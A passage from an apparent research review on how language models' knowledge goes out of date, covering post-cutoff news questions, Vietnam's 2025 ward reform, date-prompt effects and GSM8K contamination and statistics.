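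The second test, StreamingQA, consists of questions about news stories, which the model has to answer from memory. Both versions did better on later stories. But the stories run only from 2007 to 2020, and GPT-5.6 came out in 2026, so this result doesn't measure what happens after a cutoff. It shows that the date of a story affects how well a model answers questions about it, even when the story is years older than the model. One reason might be that the training data contains more text about the later stories.

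A single score averaged over many years therefore hides a trend that may be upward or downward. Thomas and colleagues tested how much this matters using 19 open-weight configurations and 12 sets of dated questions. They predicted each model's score in one year from its scores in earlier years. Predictions based on the average of all earlier years were off by 3.1 points, and those based only on the previous year's score were off by 2.0. A forecasting program that used the whole history was only slightly better, with an error of 1.9 points.

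An error of a few points can still lead to the wrong choice of model. In sorting arXiv papers by subject from their titles, a version of Qwen 3 32B that reasons before answering was the best model in 10 of the 11 years tested, but choosing by the all-years average would have meant picking Llama 3.1 70B every year. Across all the tasks, choosing by recent scores or forecasts instead roughly halved the number of choices that lost more than 2 points of accuracy.

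### News questions before and after the cutoff

The fullest evidence on how models perform before and after their training cutoff comes from Daily Oracle, a test that Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) describe in *Are LLMs Prescient?* A program turns each day's news articles into questions phrased as predictions, such as where the second known US case of bird flu in a human will be reported by March 2024. The study used 16,783 true/false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions on events from January 2020 to December 2024. A question tests memory if the event came before a model's cutoff and prediction if it came after.

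Over the period, the models' average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true/false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple choice. Dai and colleagues describe these as declines of 21.55% and 11.33%, which are relative figures equivalent to 13.9 and 6.6 percentage points.

The true/false average partly reflects refusals, which counted as wrong. Mixtral-8x7B scored 36% in 2024, below the 50% expected from random guessing, because it often declined to answer. The multiple-choice results are easier to interpret. The last two columns give the average year-to-year change, relative to the earlier year's accuracy.

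| Model | Reported cutoff | Accuracy in 2020 | Accuracy in 2024 | Yearly change before cutoff | Yearly change after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9% | 61.8% | −6.3% | −11.8% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6% | 51.6% | −4.2% | −18.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50.3% | 43.1% | +0.1% | −0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 52.4% | 47.0% | −2.2% | −1.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | 47.9% | 43.3% | −4.5% | −4.1% |

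The two strongest models declined much faster after their cutoffs than before, but the other three didn't. On true/false questions, even GPT-4 declined more slowly after its cutoff, by 2.0% a year compared with 5.8% before. The columns also cover very different lengths of time. Claude's figure after the cutoff rests on eight months, each compared with the same month a year earlier, when its training data could still contain the answers. The 11.8% drop therefore reflects a single change from recalling answers to predicting them, and there is no reason to expect it to recur every year.

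Four of the five models were already getting worse before their cutoffs. Dai and colleagues suggest that training data contains less text about the most recent months, which would fit other researchers' finding that coverage thins out gradually. The questions may also have become harder. Daily Oracle can't separate the two explanations because, unlike *Mind the Gap*, it has no control models to show how well a model with fresh data does on the same questions.

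Dai and colleagues then gave the models the five most relevant news articles that a search program found from before the event. Some runs also excluded articles published after an earlier cutoff date. Mixtral-8x7B did better with more recent articles, and its accuracy dropped noticeably just after the cutoff date. Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with articles from before its own training cutoff than with no articles. Even with recent articles, accuracy declined over the five years.

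In the last version of the test, the models received the article each question was based on, so they only had to find the answer in it. Accuracy rose to around 90%, but for most models it still declined over time. Dai and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' grasp of language, as well as their knowledge, had gone out of date. In the experiment with news stories from 2009, however, a year's difference in training data had no effect on reading comprehension. That experiment covered a much shorter period, but it compared an older model with a newer one. Daily Oracle made no such comparison, so the decline could equally come from articles or questions that became harder to follow.

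Accuracy after the cutoff also doesn't measure forecasting alone. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of Daily Oracle's true/false questions correctly by exploiting clues in the questions. A program given the outcome tends to write questions that nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. One question is whether a body will be found inside a trash can on a specific block of a street in Detroit. They estimate that over 90% of the questions are of this kind, although they call that judgement subjective.

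### Do larger models age more slowly?

There is little evidence that larger models age more slowly. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a second time-stratified model with 448 million parameters, compared with 287 million in the first. It predicted the test documents better, with 5.5% lower perplexity. But its perplexity relative to the control's rose at a similar rate to the smaller model's over the two years, and the difference was not statistically significant. By the end of 2019, the smaller model trained on recent data predicted both news collections better than the larger model trained on old data.

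A 60% increase in size is small for language models, and the two models may have aged at rates that differed by too little to detect. Lazaridou and colleagues also didn't train a fresh model of the larger size, so their test shows how quickly the larger model got worse during 2018 and 2019, but not how much it had already lost by the start of 2018.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports that a gap in time between the pretraining data and the test hurts larger models more. The researchers pretrained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022. They then trained each model further on five tasks involving news, tweets or scientific papers, using examples from a known year, and tested it on examples from various years. For each year between the pretraining data and the test, models with 1.5 billion parameters lost an average of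 0.41 points, and models with 20 million parameters lost 0.08. As in the single-year experiment, the loss was steeper when the test examples were newer than the pretraining data than when they were older.

Further training on up-to-date examples of each task did not make up for old pretraining data. The effect of old pretraining data was small, however, compared with that of outdated examples in the further training, which lowered the larger models' scores by 2.8 points a year and the smaller ones' by 2.4. The date of the pretraining data hardly mattered for the smaller models, seemingly because they had learned so little from it about any particular period. Longpre and colleagues offer much the same explanation. One exception was a Twitter task on which old pretraining data hurt the smaller models more than the larger ones (0.50 points a year, compared with 0.28).

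*TimeLMs* (Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues, 2022) varies the amount of training data but not model size, since all its models have the same architecture. The researchers trained one on 90 million tweets up to the end of 2019, then updated it every three months with another 4.2 million. By a measure similar to perplexity, the version from early 2020 was 9.5% worse on tweets from five quarters later and 13.7% worse on tweets from the end of 2021.

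Each update made the training data both larger and more recent, but the results make it possible to separate the two effects. The final update, with tweets from the last quarter of 2021, improved predictions of other tweets from that quarter by 2.2% but predictions of tweets from early 2020 by only 0.1%. If the benefit had come from the quantity of data, both should have improved noticeably. Loureiro and colleagues provide good evidence that the recency of training data matters independently of its quantity, but none on whether a model with more parameters ages more slowly.

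More recent results come from much larger models. In the test by Pęzik and colleagues, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 averaged 1.11 on the earliest events, 0.88 on those between February 2023 and May 2024, and 0.13 after that. The 4-billion-parameter version fell from 0.36 to 0.14. The larger model lost far more and ended up about level with the smaller one, because extra parameters can't store events that were never in the training data. However, the larger version declined to answer more often after its last break, 46% of the time compared with 13%, which is usually better for users than an invented answer.

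In Daily Oracle, larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones but stayed ahead. Mixtral-8x7B fell by 11.1 points on multiple-choice questions between 2020 and 2024, and its smaller relative Mistral-7B fell by 7.1, but Mixtral still finished ahead, 46.3% to 43.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 15.0 points and Gemma 2 2B lost 4.6, yet Claude finished 18.6 points ahead. Anthropic hasn't published Claude's size, but it is almost certainly far larger than Gemma.

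A model can lose more and still score higher simply because it had more to lose. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest at random among four options. Its accuracy is then

a = k + (1 − k)/4

By this formula, Claude's score after correcting for guessing fell from 69% for 2020 to 49% for 2024, a relative loss of 29%. Gemma's fell from 30% to 24%, a relative loss of 20%. Claude's decline was more than three times Gemma's in points, but only about one and a half times as large in relative terms. The relative losses for Mixtral and Mistral were 34% and 28%. The formula is crude, since models don't guess at random, and Gemma had an advantage because its cutoff was three months later than Claude's. But it does show how much of the apparent difference in ageing comes from different starting points. A model that starts near the level of guessing has little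 room to get worse, just as a model that can't do a task looks insensitive to how the prompt is worded.

The same pattern appears outside large language models. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained small networks to tell male from female students in a century of American yearbook photographs. The best networks were about 93% accurate on photographs from the period they were trained on and lost about 14 points on later years. The simplest kind started at 69% and lost 7 points, so it was still well behind on average. On the most distant years, the lead disappeared and every network's accuracy was close to chance. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect the result, showed that the accurate networks relied on precise details around the eyes, while the simplest kind used the whole picture. This may explain the larger drop, since the details that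 best separate the groups in one decade may stop doing so when hairstyles and clothing change.

The networks differed in design as well as size, but in most designs the smallest version lost less than the larger ones. The trade-off disappeared when the task was sorting arXiv papers into seven subjects. On that task, the networks Holzinger and Colletti trained all started at about the same level, and each lost about 3 points.

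## Why do models give outdated answers to questions whose new answer they know?

A model may also give an outdated answer even when its training data included the new one. Its parameters then store both answers, and the wording of the question affects which one it gives.

The clearest evidence comes from Vietnam, which on 1 July 2025 reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts, and replaced its 10,035 wards, the smallest units of local government, with 3,321. The ward of Hòa Hiệp, for example, was in the province of Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu until that day, when its area became part of Ho Chi Minh City. The reform changed thousands of facts on a single known date, and official tables give the correct answers.

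### Old answers from models that know the new map

*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) asked 67 models which province a ward is in, giving the ward's old address. In the main test, the 2025 reform had merged each ward's province into one with a different name, so the old answer was wrong. Every question came in three versions. The first was plain, the second began with "as of" and a month that came after the reform, and the third began with "after the 2025 reorganization". A model counted as knowing about the reform if it gave only the new province for at least half of the wards in the third version.

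Of the 20 models that passed, 14 gave only the new province for at most 11% of the wards when the question didn't include the date. Adding the date raised this share by at least 30 percentage points for 17 of the 20, and six models then got every ward right. The date gives no information about a reform, so the models must have recalled the new map from their training.

This count is strict. Claude Fable 5.1 gave only the new province for just 2% of the wards, but 86% of its answers mentioned the new province, usually as a correction after the old one. Models outside the Claude family almost never named both provinces, so a user would have seen no sign that the answer was out of date.

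A date might also make a model change answers that are still right. Phan and Nguyen tested this with control wards, for which the old answer still held because their province had kept its name. For GPT-6, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and the Claude Sonnet, Opus and Fable models that knew of the reform, neither prefix changed accuracy on these wards by more than 3 points. But Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 changed their answers for some of these wards to a neighbouring province and lost 18 to 21 points.

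Three models that didn't know about the reform provided a second check. All three improved when the question mentioned a reorganization. MiniMax-M3 rose from 0% to 43% correct, probably by guessing which neighbour a province had joined. When the question gave only a date, all three stayed at 8% or below. The date is therefore a better test of whether a model knows about the reform, because it hints less at the answer.

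The plain question names a district that no longer exists, so a model could reasonably take it to be about the old map. Phan and Nguyen tested this reading by asking about current wards without naming a district, using ward names that had also existed before the reform. DeepSeek still gave the old province for 82% of these names and Claude Haiku 5.5 for 49%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gave the new province first for 85% to 93%, although they had mostly given the old one for old addresses when the question left out the province. This reading therefore plausibly justifies the old answers from those two models, but not from the others.

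Most of the 20 models also knew about the reorganization but few of its details. Even when the question mentioned it, Claude Opus 5.5 could name the new ward for 65% of the renamed wards, GPT-6 for 40% and DeepSeek for at most 4%.

### The same date in two places

Many chat services put today's date in the system prompt, but models often still need a date in the question to give the current answer. The service Phan and Nguyen used to access GPT-5.5 evidently supplied the date, because the model could state it every time they asked. Yet on the plain questions, GPT-5.5 gave only the old province for every ward.

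They then asked about 80 wards, leaving the old province out of the question so that a model could not copy it. The table shows the share of answers that gave only the old province.

| Date supplied | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "Today is …" in the system prompt | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3, 29–49% for GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer |
| "As of …" in the question | 10–86% for 7 of 8 models, 1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% for 7 of 8 models, 31% for Muse-Glimmer |

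The two rows differ in phrasing as well as position, so Phan and Nguyen also tested the models with the phrases swapped and without reasoning. Moving "today is" from the system prompt into the question reduced outdated answers for six of eight models, by 14 to 76 points. Using "as of" instead of "today is" in the system prompt helped only three models and made one worse. Position therefore seems to matter more than phrasing. Phan and Nguyen designed these comparisons after seeing their first results. With 80 wards, differences of less than about 20 points could be due to chance, but many were much larger.

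Reasoning mainly helped models use a date they already had. On plain questions without a date, reasoning did not remove the preference for the old map. Claude Sonnet 5.5 named only the new province for 51% of wards without reasoning and 9% with it, because when it reasoned, it often named both provinces, with the old one first.

Letting models look up the date didn't help much either. Phan and Nguyen gave six models a tool that returns today's date, without telling them to use it. With reasoning off, five never used it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, used it for 29% of the questions but still answered with the old province each time.

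Their tentative explanation is that a date in the system prompt gives the time of the conversation, while a date in the question gives the period being asked about. A person would normally infer the second from the first, for example by assuming that someone who asks which province a town is in wants the current one.

### Dates as part of the wording

These failures are hard to classify as either outdated knowledge or prompt sensitivity, because the right answer changed with the world, but whether a model gives it depends on phrasing. In prompts without a date, GPT-6 named the correct new province for all 29 old provinces that had been merged into another when asked which province-level unit each one's area belonged to. When asked about a ward in one of those old provinces, it nearly always failed to give the new province alone. The first question would make little sense if nothing had changed,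 so its phrasing may have led the model to use the new provinces.

Claude Opus 5.5 named the new province first in 65% of its answers, and in 92% when a meaningless filler phrase came before the question. When the question left out the old province, filler had much less effect, but the Vietnamese for "currently" worked as well as a date for three Claude models. A date therefore helps partly because it indicates the time and partly because it changes the prompt. A neutral system prompt that described the model as a helpful assistant changed some results by up to 45 points. Someone who tests a model's knowledge of recent events with a single wording could conclude that it knows nothing about them, or that it is fully up to date.

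Dates can also affect answers that have nothing to do with time. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models the same questions with each date of 2024 in turn in the system prompt. On school maths problems, the gap between a model's scores on its best and worst dates averaged 7.8 points and reached 14.4 for the larger GPT-OSS model. On multiple-choice tests, the gap averaged 2.5 points and never exceeded 6.1.

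The 14-point spread covers a whole year of dates, so it overstates the difference between two typical days. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the standard deviation across dates was only 0.78% of its average score, the same as for six rewordings of the system prompt. A date that raised one model's score above its yearly average was about as likely to lower another's. So on timeless questions, changing the date has the same kind of effect as any other small edit to the prompt.

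Small changes in the average score again hide larger changes in individual answers. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) compared plausible dates from 2024 to 2026 on six open-weight models and four benchmarks. For the typical combination of model and benchmark, switching between two dates flipped 6.6% of the answers between right and wrong but changed the score by only 2.3 points. Repeating a run with the same date reproduced every output exactly, so the change of date must have caused the flips.

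Moving the date by a single day still flipped 4.3% of answers. Changing how many prompts the computer processed at once flipped 4.2%, even though this leaves the prompt unchanged and affects little more than rounding errors. Many of these flips therefore probably come from questions where two answers were almost equally likely. The Vietnam case is a different problem, because models there repeatedly gave the old answer.

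Instead of testing every day of the year, evaluators can fix the date and report it, but Zahran and colleagues found that none of eleven common evaluation tools does this by default.

### Two versions of the current year

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can have two versions of the current year, learned at different stages of training. This might explain why a model that can state today's date still answers as if it were earlier.

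One is the year a model states when someone asks. The other is implied by its verb tenses. Given the words "In 1960 there", a model should continue with "was" or "were", and given "In 2040 there", with "will". The researchers define the tense year as the first year *y* for which

P(was, were | "In *y* there") < P(is, are, will | "In *y* there")

A model's verb tenses imply a current year, which it learns in pretraining from the many sentences that combine years with verbs. In 13 pretrained models, this year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data. The year a model gives when asked becomes reliable only with instruction training. Before that stage, OLMo2-1B, a small open-weight model, gave years that varied widely with the wording of the question. Afterwards it always gave 2023. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the instruction data, the model gave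 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022.

They then trained a version of the model with a system prompt that stated the year, and tested it with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model repeated the year in the prompt in 94.6% of cases, but its tense year matched that year in only 1.7%. The tense year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt gave.

Other models varied a good deal. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B always stated the year they were given, but the tense year matched in 53.3% of cases for the 27B model and 1.1% for the 9B model. Larger models did not reliably do better, since the tense year matched more often for Qwen3.5-2B than for Qwen3.5-9B.

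This separation could explain the results with the Vietnamese addresses. A date in the system prompt may change what the model would say about the date, but not its association between a ward and its old province. An "as of" date in the question appears beside the ward's name, much as dates and facts appear together in the training text. Reasoning could connect the date to the ward, because the model can write out, before it answers, that the date falls after the reform.

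This explanation is still a conjecture, because nobody has tested it on questions about changed facts. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried two ways of inferring the current year from models' factual knowledge, and neither gave a clear result. A model's factual knowledge may not have a single "current year".

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretrained models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 8,746 changes of office, such as one company head replacing another. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the old and new names. In cases where a model preferred the old name without a date in the question and the new name with one, they copied the model's internal values at a single layer from the dated question into the undated one. At the most effective layer, this switched the answer to the new name in 72% to 85% of cases.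 These models therefore had the new answer, and the date changed their internal state in a way that helped select it.

Such cases were much rarer than in Vietnam, making up 4% to 10% of the changes that a model seemed to know. However, Hossain and colleagues counted a change as known if the new name's tokens had an average probability of about 5% or more when the question included a date. The models may have barely known many of these changes, which would lower the percentage. In the three larger models, the problem was most common for changes in 2020 and 2021, fairly late in their training data. A late change leaves little text with the new answer and many years of text with the old one. Vietnam's reform is an extreme example of a late change, but neither group measured how often each answer appeared in the training data.

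### The opposite error

*ChronoScope*, a test of more than a million short conversations generated from the database Wikidata, suggests that models don't simply prefer old answers, since they also have trouble with questions about the past. Each conversation starts with a dated question, and the follow-up questions often leave the date out. For example, a user might ask who was prime minister of the United Kingdom in 2012 and then who the deputy was. The second question is still about 2012, but a model may name a more recent deputy.

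*Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen, 2026) measured how often models gave the present-day answer when it differed from the historical one. When the conversation contained the correct answers to all earlier questions, GPT-4 did so 16% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 20% and GPT-3.5 23%. Six open-weight models did so 2% to 8% of the time. When the models had to rely on their own earlier answers instead, the rates for the three commercial models rose to between 22% and 28%.

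Atri and colleagues conclude that stronger models find it harder to set aside what they know about the present. They may be right, but a model can drift to the present-day answer only if it knows that answer. GPT-4 was the most accurate model in the test, while several open-weight models were wrong most of the time for reasons other than drift. Among the three commercial models, the most accurate drifted least. All of the models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

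Both errors may occur because the model fails to identify which period a question is about and gives the answer most strongly associated with the question's words. For an address in Vietnam, that is the old province, which appears in decades of text. For a public office, it may be a recent holder who was constantly in the news. Simply pushing models towards newer answers would therefore fix one error and worsen the other.

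### What models say they know

A model could avoid many outdated answers if it recognized where its knowledge was unreliable and looked those answers up. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognize this, using 2,226 facts about US share prices, economic statistics and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. The models chose among three or four possible values and, in a separate question, had to say whether they knew the answer or were guessing. The researchers measured accuracy mostly on months when repeating the previous month's value would have been wrong, so that a correct answer was more likely to come from recall than luck.

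GPT-5 answered 76% of these questions correctly, compared with about 27% expected from guessing, but it claimed to know only 38% of the full set. The full set includes facts too recent for the model to know, so the gap between 76% and 38% overstates how much GPT-5 underreported its knowledge. Within the period its knowledge covered, GPT-5 claimed not to know 46% of the facts but answered 75% of those correctly. For example, it denied knowing Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then gave the exact value, $55.51, as a guess.

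Other models made the opposite error. Qwen3-8B claimed to know 71% of the facts but answered only 36% correctly. Llama 3.3 70B kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance.

Qian and colleagues also instructed the models to answer as they would have on a date before the outcome. GPT-5's claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. As with the stated year and the tense year, the prompt changed the model's description of itself but not what it had learned. In forecasting tests on past events, a model may therefore present a remembered result as a prediction.

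A model's confidence is also a poor guide to whether a fact has changed since the model was trained. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, studied six models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, using facts that had changed after each model's training data ended. They scored detection methods by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen changed fact above a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5. Methods based on the model's confidence scored between 0.49 and 0.54 on average, while a simple classifier trained on the model's internal values scored 0.83 to 0.95.

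It isn't obvious how a model's internal values could show that a fact changed after training. They may reflect something related, such as how long the last known holder had been in office. When Hossain and colleagues tried to detect cases where a model knew both the old and the new answer, their classifier scored only 0.47 to 0.66. A model's internal values may therefore help identify facts that changed after its training, but researchers have not yet found a reliable signal for cases where the model knows the new answer and still gives the old one.

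### How well do the repairs work?

Adding a date to the question is the easiest fix. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, a date recovered the new name in 61% to 81% of the cases where a model had learned it but defaulted to the old one. A date can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Phan and Nguyen cite a 2026 study by Wallat and colleagues in which stating the date and the model's cutoff brought mostly small gains on facts that changed in 2025.

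Adding a date to a question can also make answers worse, as it did for Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 on the control wards in Vietnam. When Phan and Nguyen had DeepSeek rewrite each question to include the date, all six models that answered the rewritten questions gave fewer outdated answers. But DeepSeek also inserted the old province as a fact into 7 of the 80 questions, and the rewriting lowered accuracy on the control wards by 8 to 12 points.

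A search tool can supply facts that a model never learned, but it may find old documents alongside new ones. Phan and Nguyen tested this with seven small models that did not know about the reform. Given a passage written after the reform, the models answered 71% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they received both an old and a new passage of the same kind, 14% to 30% of their answers were outdated, compared with 2% to 19% with the new passage alone. Labelling each passage with its date reduced the outdated answers by at most 4 percentage points.

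Five models that already knew about the reform gave outdated answers at most 5% of the time with the same mixed passages. The difference widened when the old passage was a short, direct statement and the new one came from Wikipedia. The small models then gave outdated answers 32% to 62% of the time, and the others 1% to 16%. Prior knowledge may help a model decide which passage to trust, but the five models were also mostly larger or from different developers, which could explain the difference instead. Most of the passages were cleaner than ordinary web pages, so search would probably work less well in practice than it did here.

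For questions about the past, search can favour documents that are too new. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested models on 312 questions about German law. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order is unlawful, but would have been allowed after the law changed that August. Web search helped inconsistently on such questions and often led models to apply the newer law.

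A stricter kind of search first extracted the date of the events from the question, then retrieved only the versions of the law in force on that date. This worked much better for questions about both old and new law, because the model no longer had to choose between versions. The method requires a dated archive of every version, which exists for German statutes but not for most of the web.

**Further training.** Of these repairs, only continued training on recent text changes the associations themselves. The developers of OLMo2 pretrained it in two stages on different data. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that between the stages, the tense year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller version and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger. Changing only the years in the instruction data had a more limited effect. It brought the tense year within three years of the target for targets of 2017, 2029 and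 2041, but for targets of 1988 and 2223 the tense year stayed at 2020 and 2022.

Directly editing selected parameters moved the year implied by the model's verb tenses to within six years of each of the eight targets, but the model still stated its old year when asked. A separate edit corrected the stated year but left the tenses almost unchanged.

The model that Lazaridou and colleagues kept training on new text also got worse at predicting older text. For someone asking what the law was in 2017, that loss could outweigh the benefit of newer knowledge.

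No one has yet measured whether continued training would make a model use Vietnam's new map by default, but successive Claude models provide some indirect evidence. Of the 13 that Phan and Nguyen tested, the four oldest did not know about the reform and the other nine did. On plain questions, seven of those nine gave the new province alone for at most 10% of wards, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did so for about half. More recent training data may explain part of this difference, but it can't explain all of it, because Claude Haiku 5.5, from the same generation, still gave the old province almost every time.

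## Do lower scores on fresh test questions show brittleness, or leaked answers and weak statistics?

Language models often score lower on new questions than on the published test that the questions imitate. Some researchers think this shows that models recite solutions they have seen instead of working problems out. The best-studied example is GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Leaked answers probably inflated some small models' scores on it. But the evidence that models fail when only the names and numbers change is weak, and the scores of the strongest models of 2024 dropped little or not at all.

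### Four possible causes

A lower score on new questions can have any of four causes, and several may apply at once.

| Cause | What happened | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The training data contained the old questions or their answers | The drop is larger in models that can reproduce the old questions, and absent in models trained before the test came out |
| Brittleness | The model can solve a problem in one form but fails after a harmless change | The drop remains when the old answers can't have leaked and the new questions are equally hard |
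| Harder questions | The new questions need more steps or larger numbers | People also do worse on them, as do models that never saw the old test |
| Chance | The model was lucky on the old questions or unlucky on the new ones | The drop is no larger than another random choice of questions could produce |

Contamination and brittleness are easy to confuse, because a model that has memorized an answer will fail when the numbers change, just as a brittle model does. If the old test leaked, the old score was too high and the new one is a fair measure of the model's ability. A brittle model will also make mistakes when there are small changes to problems it never memorized.

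### New problems matched to an old test

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, took care to make their new problems no harder than those in GSM8K. The researchers were at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. Their annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and then, without help from a language model, wrote a new one that needed about the same number of steps. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a final quality review. The researchers then removed 170 so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with large numbers. The remaining 1,205 problems make up GSM1k.

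People could hardly tell the new problems from those in GSM8K. Shown four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 new ones. Two language models whose training data dated from before 2021 also did about equally well on both sets, although models that old solve so few problems that their scores have little room to fall.

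Accuracy on the new problems was up to 8% lower than on GSM8K. Nearly all the models in the Mistral family and Microsoft's Phi family did worse, whatever their size, but the GPT, Gemini and Claude models of the time lost little or nothing. Even the models with large drops hadn't simply memorized answers. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

To look for leaks, Zhang and colleagues measured how readily each model would generate the text of GSM8K:

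(1/c) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

This is the log-probability that pretraining increases, summed over a problem's tokens and divided by its number of characters, *c*, so that models that split text into different tokens can be compared. Models that assigned GSM8K problems a higher log-probability per character tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. This is some evidence of contamination, but it leaves most of the differences between models unexplained.

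Some models also fit poorly with the idea that leaked test problems explain the drops. The public training data of the Llemma models included a few GSM8K problems, yet those models scored almost as well on the fresh questions. Math-Shepherd, a model trained for maths, had one of the largest drops but did not assign GSM8K's text an especially high probability. Its training used a second model to score each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this second model leaked the correct steps. Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on it, by collecting similar problems for training or by releasing whichever version scores best on the test.

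Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop on the fresh questions. The company is unlikely to have kept GSM8K out of the training data of its largest model alone. The researchers therefore think that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, even if the test was in its training data.

### The same problems with new names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, took an easier approach. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. In one original problem, a child has 62 toys, of which 31 are building blocks, 8 are stuffed animals, 9 are stacking rings and the rest are bouncy balls. The answer is 14 balls. A variant has 238 toys, with 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals and 30 rings, so the answer is 90.

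The researchers tested 25 models on the 100 original problems and on 50 sets of 100 variants. In a separate test, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that sounded relevant but was meant not to affect the answer. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-trained) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
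| Llama 3 8B (instruction-trained) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models did worse because they cannot reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data. They mentioned contamination as another possible reason for the drop between the first two columns. Many people have cited the study as proof that language models cannot reason.

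The two kinds of change need to be considered separately, because the drops are mostly small in the middle column and very large in the last.

### How much could chance explain?

A score on 100 problems is not very precise. If a model's true accuracy is 85%, the standard error of its score is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.036

or about 3.6 percentage points. About one time in 20, such a model would score below 78% or above 92% just because of which problems were in the test. A drop from 88% to 82% is therefore weak evidence by itself.

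Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the 50 scores on the variants differed significantly from the original score, which they treated as exact. That ignores most of the uncertainty. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, allowed for error in both scores and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, while one did significantly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues have since conceded that their results are not significant under these assumptions, though they don't accept the assumptions.

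Two of those four results may not be real. In the original study, Llama 3 8B scores 74.6% on the variants both before and after instruction training, and Gemma 7B scores 25.6% both times. This looks like a copying error, which would explain why, before instruction training, Llama appeared to gain 14 points and Gemma appeared to lose 24.

The simple formula isn't quite right for this test either, because the original problems and the variants come from the same templates. A model that finds the toy problem easy will probably get both the original and the variants right. Comparing the two versions of each template, called pairing, removes much of the variation in difficulty between templates. The uncertainty about the difference between the two scores can then be smaller than the formula gives.

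Sharing templates also has a cost. The 5,000 variants look like a large sample, but they are not 5,000 independent tests of a model. If a model misunderstands how the toys add up, it may get all 50 versions wrong for the same reason, and the last 49 add almost nothing to what the first one showed. It is like asking 100 families about their diet and interviewing 50 members of each. A standard formula gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative:

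n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here *n* is the total number of questions, *m* is the number from each template, and *r* is the correlation between a model's results on questions from the same template. With 5,000 questions, 50 per template and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of questions is 5,000/25.5, or about 196. For a model with 85% accuracy, the standard error is then about 2.6 points, instead of the 0.5 points that 5,000 independent questions would give.

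Gemma 2 9B's scores varied less among the 50 sets of variants than chance alone would predict for independent sets, although Mirzadeh and colleagues treated their range of more than 12 points as suspicious. For a model with 79% accuracy, independent sets of 100 questions would give a standard deviation of 4.1 points, while Gemma's was 3.0. As Ivanova and colleagues point out, the scores probably varied less than expected because every set reused the same templates.

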